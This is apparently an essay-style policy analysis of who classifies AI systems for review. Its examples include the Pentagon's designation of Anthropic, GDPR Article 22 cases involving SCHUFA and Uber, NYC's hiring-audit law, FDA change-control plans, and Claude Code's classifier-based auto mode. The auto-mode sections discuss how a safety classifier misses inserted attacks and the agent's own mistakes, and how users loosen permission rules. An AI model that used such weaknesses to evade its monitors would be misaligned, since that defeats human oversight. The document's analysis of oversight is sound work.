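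On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The judges found, by two votes to one, "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

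Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the ruling stands until it acts. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

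A win for Anthropic would not restore its power to classify. Even the August ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the department planned to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. In June, the White House turned the Pentagon's position into general policy with NSPM-11, a memorandum on national security AI. It directs agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system or materially modify it, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

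That leaves decisions about autonomous weapons with the department that wants to use them, subject to whatever Congress requires. Such a limit was never very secure in a company's contract, though. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for some national security uses, and it could have dropped the remaining two limits without asking anyone outside the company.

### An AI model as the classifying authority

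The argument for letting a model classify a coding agent's actions has two premises:

1. When actions are frequent, whoever classifies them should stop as much harm as possible without blocking too much useful work.
2. A model stops far more harm than a person who has to judge each action.

If both premises are true, a model should do the classifying. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is good evidence for the second premise, and another test supports it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

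But people designed these dangerous actions to test the classifier, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect. An agent usually avoids commands it recognises as dangerous, so the harmful commands it does run are often ones it judged safe. A classifier with similar training may make the same mistake.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the dangerous commands in a test are obvious and 20% are subtle. The classifier blocks 99% of the obvious ones and 49% of the subtle ones, so its overall score is 89%, the same as in Anthropic's experiment. If a well-trained agent never attempts the obvious ones, the classifier will block only 49% of the dangerous commands the agent does attempt. The agent is safer, but the classifier is a much weaker second check than its 89% score suggests.

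The size of this effect is unknown. Anthropic's classifier missed a larger share of the real cases in its early test than of the commands planted in front of testers, but the sample of real cases is too small and the tests are too different for the comparison to be conclusive. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier doesn't remove a misconception that both models already have. It might help to use another company's model as the classifier, or to show the classifier what a command does in an isolated copy of the project.

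Having a person approve each action would help very little, since the testers caught hardly any of the commands that the classifier let through. People would do more good by carefully examining a small random sample of the actions it allowed. They could then estimate how much the classifier misses, which they can't do from permission prompts.

People want a classifying authority to catch harm, but they also want somebody to answer for mistakes. If an agent deletes a customer's data in auto mode, the vendor can point out that the developer chose that mode, and the developer can reply that the vendor trained the classifier. A permission prompt would attribute the decision to the developer, but a developer who has already clicked through 50 prompts has little real control. A contract that states who pays when the classifier fails would provide more accountability than a prompt, and it would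 work just as well if a model decided which actions need approval.

A company can legitimately use a model to protect code it owns, much as it might hire a security firm, because the company owns what it is risking. A person whose benefit claim goes through a government system never agreed to let a model decide whether the claim deserves human attention. A legislature could authorise this, but it would be approving judgements that nobody has written down, because a model applying a standard such as "beyond what the user asked for" partly decides what the standard covers as it goes. Good catch rates in coding therefore justify letting a model classify decisions mainly where the people at risk have chosen this.

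### What the people affected can do

People affected by an AI decision can sometimes contest it, but they seldom have any say in how the system was classified. Canada gives them the most information. Departments must publish their assessments, give notice that they use an automated system, explain refusals, and tell people how to challenge them. Yet the questionnaire gives little weight to consultation. The consultation questions are worth 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk, and a department needs only 62 to earn the deduction, so it could consult nobody and still qualify.

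In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act. People can also ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III, but they lose this right if the system's maker successfully claims the exception from high-risk classification in Article 6(3). A wrong classification is then harder to discover, because the people who might have noticed it are no longer entitled to ask how the system was used.

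M-25-21 gives people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies have been slow to show that they provide this. When FedScoop checked in April 2026, the State Department's inventory had no information about an appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Even if someone wins an appeal, they only get a new decision in their own case, and the agency can still treat the system as not high-impact for everyone else.

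Agencies and makers could let affected people, or groups that represent them, request a reclassification and receive a published answer. A union could then challenge the label on a hiring tool, and a patients' group could challenge the label on a diagnostic program. Unlike self-classification, this would involve people who have an interest in finding labels that are too lenient. It would not help civilians near a military target, because they usually have no vote in the country that fields the weapon and the classification may be secret.

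## How organisations avoid the boundary

An organisation that classifies its own system can avoid the strict duties by making the system less dangerous. It can also avoid them by gaming, which means changing the system's description or form so that it falls outside the boundary while its effect stays the same.

Suppose the maker of the recruitment tool described earlier removes the fit score, so that recruiters see applications in the order they arrive. Recruiters have more to read, but the software no longer ranks applicants. This is an honest redesign, so the tool deserves its lighter classification. If the maker instead keeps the score and renames it a "suggested reading order", recruiters will still read the same 50 applications, and the other 450 applicants will be no better off.

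A regulator can rarely prove why an organisation changed its process, but it can compare what happens to applicants before and after the change. Many changes fall between evasion and real improvement. A new reviewer who stops one in seven bad decisions makes a system slightly safer, but hardly enough to justify dropping every other duty.

### A narrow statement of purpose

EU law classifies AI systems and medical devices by the use the maker states, so the easiest way for a maker to avoid stricter rules is to state fewer uses. The AI Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. A company that sells a document summariser to personnel departments may know that recruiters will ask it who the best applicant is, but it would like the law to treat that as misuse.

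The European Commission's draft guidelines make it harder for an AI maker to avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer, because a disclaimer in one document does not outweigh marketing that promotes high-risk uses. A maker that rules out hiring in all its documents and marketing would probably still avoid the category, even if many customers used the system for hiring anyway. The high-risk duties would then pass to those customers, some of whom would not know it.

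No authority has enforced this reading, because the duties for listed uses start only in December 2027. New York City already requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to that law, describes one employer that published an audit but put a long disclaimer in front of it, arguing that the law did not cover its tool. This defensive drafting let the employer point to the audit if the law applied, while keeping grounds to refuse any further demands.

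Lawmakers can prevent the simplest relabelling if they define systems by function. When the California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from its draft rules on automated decisions, a commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms "AI" and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, whatever it is called. Companies can still argue that their technology does not replace human decisions.

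### One decision in two steps

A company can also split a decision, giving software the part that matters and somebody else the part the law regulates. The most important test of this practice came under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although worded as a right, it works as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result.

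SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies these estimates to lenders as scores. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only provided information and its business partners made the actual decisions.

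On that account, Article 22 gave OQ very little. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court warned that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as a preparatory act.

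Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the ruling puts the duty on the credit agency as well as the lender. It also means a bank employee's signature on the refusal comes too late, because the decision that counts was made when the software produced the score, which nobody reviewed. The AI Act's exception for preparatory tasks might have let organisations avoid human review this way again, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and that includes credit scoring.

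The judges did not specify how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, they relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. Suppose one bank refuses 97% of applicants with a low score and another refuses 60%. The ruling plainly covers the first bank's practice, but it sets no threshold for deciding whether the second's is covered. One agency may supply both banks, so the same score could count as a decision about one bank's customers but only as information about the other's, and the agency might not know which.

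### A reviewer who changes nothing

Because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can try to avoid it by involving a person in the decision. Uber used this defence after it permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, but Uber argued that two members of its risk team had made the final decision, following internal protocols that required them to consider other facts.

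A lower court accepted this in 2021, according to the law firm De Clercq's note *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. WageIndicator's case summary *Uber / Drivers* reports that Uber had not shown that its Kraków risk team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The judges saw no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding what to do.

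The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The judges thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough, according to *Uber judgment*, an account by another law firm, BDK Advokati.

Uber had to explain what the reviewers had done, and the drivers did not have to prove that they had done nothing. This was fair because only Uber had the records. The interview is a weaker test, because a company could hold a five-minute call with no intention of changing its decision. It does partly serve as a hearing, since a driver can mention a closed road that explains a suspicious detour. The Amsterdam judges also ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that a court imposed €584,000 in penalty payments in October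 2023 because the company had not complied.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger. The fine concerned decisions made with no human review, rather than nominal review. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

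Uber has appealed and says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Like SCHUFA's defence, this divides one process into a provisional step for software and a final step for people. The Dutch authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right, since a driver locked out of the app earns nothing from it. A human review a week later cannot restore the work the driver has missed.

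### What counts as real involvement

The text of Article 22 does not define how much a person has to do. California and the United Kingdom have recently tried to.

California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. They apply when a business makes a significant decision about a consumer with technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules define "substantially replaces" as using the output "to make a decision without human involvement", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has the authority to make or change the decision, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *California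 Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

An employee fails this test if they aren't allowed to overrule the software or don't understand the score. However, the three conditions describe only the reviewer and the procedure, so a business could meet them with a trained, authorised employee who opens every file but almost never notices a mistake.

A business whose reviewer meets these conditions is entirely outside California's final rules on automated decisions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call this the "human involvement" exception and present it as a way to avoid burdensome compliance work. An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included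 many ranking tools where a person makes the final decision. The exception could encourage businesses to give reviewers real authority, but it also gives them a reason to claim they have done so, whether or not it is true.

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". That wording is vaguer than California's, but less depends on it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old law banned most solely automated decisions with significant effects, while the new one generally allows them with safeguards. A company that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to hire somebody to click "approve", but more people will receive decisions that nobody has reviewed.

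| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | California | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must do | More than a symbolic act, in the Amsterdam judges' reading | Understand the output, analyse it with other information, and have authority to change the decision | Take a "meaningful" part |
| If the person does enough | Article 22 does not apply | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply |
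| If not | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, but consumers have rights to notice, access and opting out | Generally allowed, with safeguards |

The parallel UK rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), add that anyone assessing whether a person meaningfully reconsidered a decision must consider how far profiling produced the result. They also let a minister specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A government under pressure to clear a backlog could use that power to declare a cursory review sufficient, although it could equally declare one insufficient.

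For now, most organisations have to work from guidance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, recommends review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". Timeliness is a useful addition because California's three conditions do not cover when the review must happen or how long the reviewer should have.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

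The least visible way for an organisation to avoid the boundary is to decide that its system falls outside the definition and tell nobody. This requires no redesign and no reviewer. The best-studied example comes from New York City's Local Law 144.

Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias. They must publish the result and notify applicants. The law covers machine-learning tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, and the city's rules define that as any of three practices:

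- relying on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone;
- giving that output more weight than any other single criterion;
- using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

All three depend on what the employer does internally. Suppose an employer weights a tool's score at 40%, an interview at 35% and references at 25%. The law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 37%, 38% and 25%, the law no longer covers the tool, because the interview now counts for slightly more than the score. Very few applicants would get a different result, and none could see that the weights had changed.

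In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* reports that the study found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law, but the figures cannot show that. An employer without a published audit might:

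- use no such tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- be waiting for an auditor;
- have an audit that it chose to keep private;
- notify applicants by email or post instead of online;
- have put the documents somewhere the students did not find.

Some of these are breaches and others are lawful. The study calls the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer without documents has broken the law or was never subject to it. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they do not know how many are required to.

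The employers' own explanations point to the third possibility. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and many may have been right. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. It avoided the law by changing what happened to applicants, so this was not gaming. Some others had posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other criterion.

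Some employers also appear to have kept bad results private. Audit providers told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of covered systems and then declined to publish them. US employment lawyers use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%, although the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 80% for two groups.

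New York's law gives employers a reason to decide that it does not apply to them. It does not forbid them to use a biased tool, but a published audit with a poor ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination under other laws. An employer that decides the law does not apply avoids that risk and doesn't have to tell anybody, whereas US federal agencies must write down their reasons when they decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

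The city did little to check whether employers were complying with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had received only two complaints. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city reached the right place. These figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company that benefits if employers worry about enforcement. The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it. Timko and Schmidt write in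 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Public registers

With a register, companies need to do little more than fill in a form, though they may object to revealing which tools they use. A register would have made audits easier to find in New York, where each employer posts its audit on its own website. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months and having extensive difficulty locating them.

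A register of AI systems lists only those that organisations report. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and a 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city answered that its March 2026 list had a record number of entries, but that may reflect either better reporting or just more tools.

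A register would work better if organisations also had to declare when they had nothing to register. Every employer above a certain size could be required to state each year whether it uses a covered tool and, if it uses hiring software that it considers exempt, explain why. Failing to file would then be a breach, and a false statement would give investigators a specific claim to disprove. Some of the extra work would fall on thousands of employers with nothing to hide. The AI Act partly does this by making companies register the systems they exempt, but a maker that thinks its product is not on the list of high-risk uses at all does not have to file anything.

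### Tests of effect

A regulator could ignore a system's stated purpose and look at what the system does to people. The SCHUFA judges did this when they considered how often a low score led to a refusal. The approach worked in that case, but slowly. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the court ruled in December 2023.

The main drawback of a test of effect is uncertainty. A maker can read a list of uses before it writes any code, but it can't know how heavily customers will rely on a score that doesn't exist yet. Regulators would therefore need to apply the test after the system is in use, and mostly to the organisation using it.

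A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If loan officers refuse 97% of the applicants who receive poor scores from software, they may be copying the score, or they may be reaching the same conclusion on their own. A bank could test this by giving officers a random sample of files without the scores. If they still refuse 95% of the low-scoring applicants, the score has little effect on their decisions. If they refuse only 50%, it determines many of them. With 200 files at 20 minutes each, the test would take about 67 hours of staff time. A bank could spare that time, but a landlord with three flats probably couldn't. The test also measures only how much officers rely on the score, so the bank would need files with known errors to learn whether they catch the software's mistakes.

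### Outside audit

New York's experience with audits that companies commission of themselves is discouraging. Gerchick and colleagues found the published audits inadequate as evaluations of bias. The employer chooses and pays the auditors, who often have no access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model. *Null Compliance* cites studies of air pollution in which researchers found false data from both companies and their third-party auditors.

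An audit happens only after an employer has decided that the law covers its tool, and nobody audits that decision, which is the deeper problem for classification. The Comptroller's work is more encouraging. Auditors who answered to neither the employers nor the city department reviewed the same 32 companies as the department and found 17 potential problems, many more than the department had. This was one audit of a small group, and some of the 17 cases might turn out to be lawful. Still, it suggests that public money would do more good if it paid for independent checks on a random sample of organisations, including those that claim to be exempt.

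### Penalties for misclassification

Penalties are easier to write into law than to impose, because the authority has to prove that the organisation misclassified its system. Very large penalties can also push cautious companies to put harmless tools in the strict class. Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* (2026) notes that authorities will be able to penalise misclassification under the AI Act. The duties have been postponed, so there is no record of whether this deters anyone.

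Uber's fine is the closest evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Uber engaged in the conduct between 2018 and 2022 and has since stopped, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The threat of a fine and the drivers' lawsuits may both have contributed. The appeal could take years. As CNIL notes, the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 after the same drivers' complaint. Those fines were for poor information and for data transfers outside the EU, not for automated decisions.

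A company that thinks only about money will misclassify a system if the saving exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Under Local Law 144, the penalty is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the city had a 1% chance of catching an employer in a year, the expected penalty would be at most $5,475, and an employer could save money by ignoring the law whenever an audit cost more than that. Random checks that raised the chance to 10% would raise the expected penalty to as much as $54,750 with the same fine. The city council would first have to give the city department the power to investigate on its own initiative, because the law as written relies on complaints.

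## How the boundary moves over time

A boundary can also drift, meaning that what people review changes without anyone deciding to change it. Drift differs from gaming, in which people deliberately avoid the rule, as when a company renames its fit score a "suggested reading order" to escape review. It also differs from open revision, in which the people responsible for a rule announce a change and have to defend it. Lawmakers did this when they narrowed the definition of a safety component in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and published their reasons, which anyone who disagrees can challenge.

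The boundary can drift when a system changes but the rule stays the same, as when a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool. It can also drift when users loosen a rule, usually one exception at a time. Finally, a vendor can change a default setting, which affects every customer who never chose their own setting.

### Which updates need a new review

AI software can change every week, so a regime that reviews products before use needs to say which changes require another review.

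| | EU AI Act | Pentagon directive | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a new review | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A modification that takes an approved autonomous weapon outside the scope of its approval | A significant change that the plan does not cover |
| What the change is compared with | The first conformity assessment | The weapon that senior officials approved | The plan that the FDA authorised |
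| Who judges first | Whoever makes the change | The service or agency responsible for the weapon | The maker |
| What the new review involves | A new conformity assessment | Approval before development and again before fielding | A new submission to the FDA |

*Article 43* of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", even if only its current customer will use it. The Act's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Makers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in Annex III, so they decide whether their own change is substantial and, if it is, check their own work again.

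The definition of a substantial modification is hard to apply to ordinary updates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the system's legal provider.

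Schnurr finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, which may make the tool less accurate for some groups.
- It changes the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Drift can affect applicants without any new code or data. For example, someone at the retailer might raise the shortlist cut-off only to save an afternoon's work, but if that shrinks the shortlist from 100 applications to 50, recruiters will read half as many.

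Drift can also start in a different product. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn nurses when patients deteriorate afterwards. The warning system sets tighter alarm limits for patients whom the first system rates as high-risk. The first system then receives a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves 50 patients from high risk to low risk, nurses will get fewer warnings about them, although nobody has changed the warning system or decided that nurses should check on those patients less. There may have been no substantial modification to either system.

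Under a Department of Defense directive, a modified autonomous weapon can fall outside its earlier approval if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets, or expected countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantial". If senior officials had approved a drone to hunt armoured vehicles in open desert, a version meant for suburbs would need both approvals again, but a version that recognises the same vehicles slightly better probably would not.

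Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, the military must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. It must also monitor whether a change in the weapon's surroundings calls for more tests. But more tests do not automatically send the weapon back to the three senior officials, so whether they review it again depends largely on how broadly they worded their first approval.

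### Approving updates in advance

When makers of AI devices first submit a device to the FDA, they can ask it to authorise a plan for future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

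Fibresolve, AI software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already had such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The maker also had to keep the patients used for training separate from those used for testing, and compare the two versions' performance in patient subgroups.

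*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give general permission for a device to keep learning by itself, take on new uses or receive any replacement model the maker chooses.

Few makers have used this option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The FDA first issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024, too late for most of these devices, so the share may have risen since.

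Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as a substantial modification if its maker planned and documented them in the first assessment. However, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has no procedure equivalent to the FDA's plans. Schnurr observes that makers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad one leaves more room for later changes. The FDA can reject a plan that is too broad, but for most listed uses in the EU, no outside body examines the assessment beforehand.

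Change control plans work well against drift caused by updates, because they require somebody to decide in advance how far a device may change. They help less when the device stays the same but its patients change. A tool trained on one hospital's patients may slowly become less accurate as the local population ages. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot record this gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event.

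They built a monitoring system that might detect it sooner. In a test with real records from two hospitals, it flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the second hospital as different and raised no false alarms about batches from the first. But it only detects changes in a model's input data, so it would miss a change in what the same data mean, for example if a new treatment made an old warning sign harmless.

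Their system also compares retrained models with a fixed reference, which helps protect against drift. Suppose a regulator lets each update be up to 1.5 percentage points less sensitive than the previous version. After ten updates, a tool that once found 90% of tumours might find only 75%, even though every update passed. If each version had to stay within 1.5 points of the original, the tool's sensitivity could never fall below 88.5%.

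### Chains of precedent

The AI Act and the Pentagon directive both compare a changed system with the version originally assessed. The usual US route for a new medical device has no such fixed baseline. The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called a predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 AI devices that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. All 25 of the devices that help with diagnosis descend from two originals: QuantX, which looks for breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones. Some of their descendants do very different work:

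- OsteoDetect served as the predicate for Transpara, which finds breast lesions on mammograms. Transpara's descendants include a device for prostate cancer.
- Another line from OsteoDetect runs through a second fracture detector to software that detects collapsed lungs.
- A breast ultrasound tool in QuantX's line served as the predicate for EchoGo Pro, which detects coronary artery disease.

Only four later devices do the same job as OsteoDetect. Each comparison may have been reasonable on its own, since a fracture detector and a breast lesion detector both mark suspicious areas on an image. Youssef and colleagues accept that the comparisons may meet the FDA's definition of equivalence. But nobody seems to have decided that software for broken bones was a good starting point for judging software for prostate cancer.

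The chains can also start with devices that don't use AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and traced more than a third back to a first-generation device without AI. The devices' tasks often changed along these chains, especially in radiology. In 2024, Almarie and colleagues found that 50 of the 141 different predicates that makers relied on were not AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain could gain four or five links in a decade.

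The FDA still examines each new device and does not clear a prostate tool based on fracture data, so these chains are less alarming than they first appear. Drift is also not inevitable. Youssef and colleagues traced all 67 devices for prioritising urgent scans to a single original and found no mismatch in what the devices did. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI, although a recall requires somebody to notice a problem.

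A device that cites a distant predicate can avoid review as a new kind of product. In 2024, only nine of the 168 AI devices went through that review, which took a median of 372 days, compared with 151 for the equivalence route. The FDA could keep the faster route and still limit drift by asking makers to compare a new device with the first one in its chain as well as the latest. If the new device no longer treated the same disease or did the same task as the first, the maker would have to explain why the old precedent still applied.

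### How users loosen their own rules

In coding agents, the boundary can move without any change to the product. Suppose a developer gets tired of approving Python tests and writes a rule that lets the agent run any command beginning with `python`. The developer was thinking only of tests, but the agent can now also run a Python script that deletes every file in the project, and nobody considered whether deletions still needed human sign-off.

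Anthropic's settings data for June 2026 suggest that this is common. About half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic gives 48% as the share whose rules allowed any command or nearly any. That seems most likely to be a share of all active users, which would mean that about 97% of those who wrote a rule allowed almost anything. It could also be a share of those who wrote rules, which would be about 24% of all active users.

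The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A security manager who checked the settings in March and again in June could have found them noticeably looser, with no single event to explain the change. At some point, 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

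These figures measure how often the program could skip a prompt, not how much dangerous work went unreviewed. Review can also weaken when developers keep the prompts, since people catch fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulate.

Auto mode reverses some of this loosening because it ignores rules broad enough to let any code run, but it leaves them in the settings file. If a developer switches back to Manual mode to be more careful with a live database, the old Python rule, which they may have forgotten writing, applies again.

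### From research preview to default

Claude Code's auto mode went from an experiment to the normal setting in about five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, with business and developer access to follow. Before then, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file edit and shell command. Developers had to turn the new mode on, and Anthropic recommended using it only in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

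On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its main subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the permission classifier uses. Large companies and customers using Claude Code through a cloud provider still had to choose the mode themselves, though Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic said that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on three subscription plans.

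These changes were open revision by Anthropic, which published its reasons, but they can still be drift for a customer. At a hypothetical company with 30 developers on the Team plan and no policy on permissions, the developers approved most of the agent's commands in July, and a classifier was approving most of them by September. Nobody at the company had decided to stop requiring human sign-off. The notice about the change appeared in the product, where developers would see it but a security manager might not.

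The new default removed most prompts for developers who had approved each command, but it added a check for those who moved from bypass mode. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permissions altogether. Anthropic reports that the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. This figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, but almost all of them would have run in bypass mode.

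Anthropic had stronger evidence for the August change than for the October one. Before August, it had compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, hired outside companies to attack it and examined sessions from real use. It says the data it published are specifically about Claude Code. It used what it learned to improve auto mode in its other products, but the October announcement gave no separate figures for them. A classifier that recognises a dangerous shell command may be worse at recognising a harmful message to a customer.

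### When loosening is learning

There is a good argument that much of this loosening is learning from experience. A new employee's manager may check every invoice for three months and then only the large ones, and few people would call that a failure of oversight. A developer who has watched an agent run the same tests 300 times knows more about that command than on the first day. Exempting safe cases from review also leaves people with more attention for dangerous ones. On this view, a boundary that never loosened would be the bigger problem, because people would keep reviewing things they already had good reason to trust.

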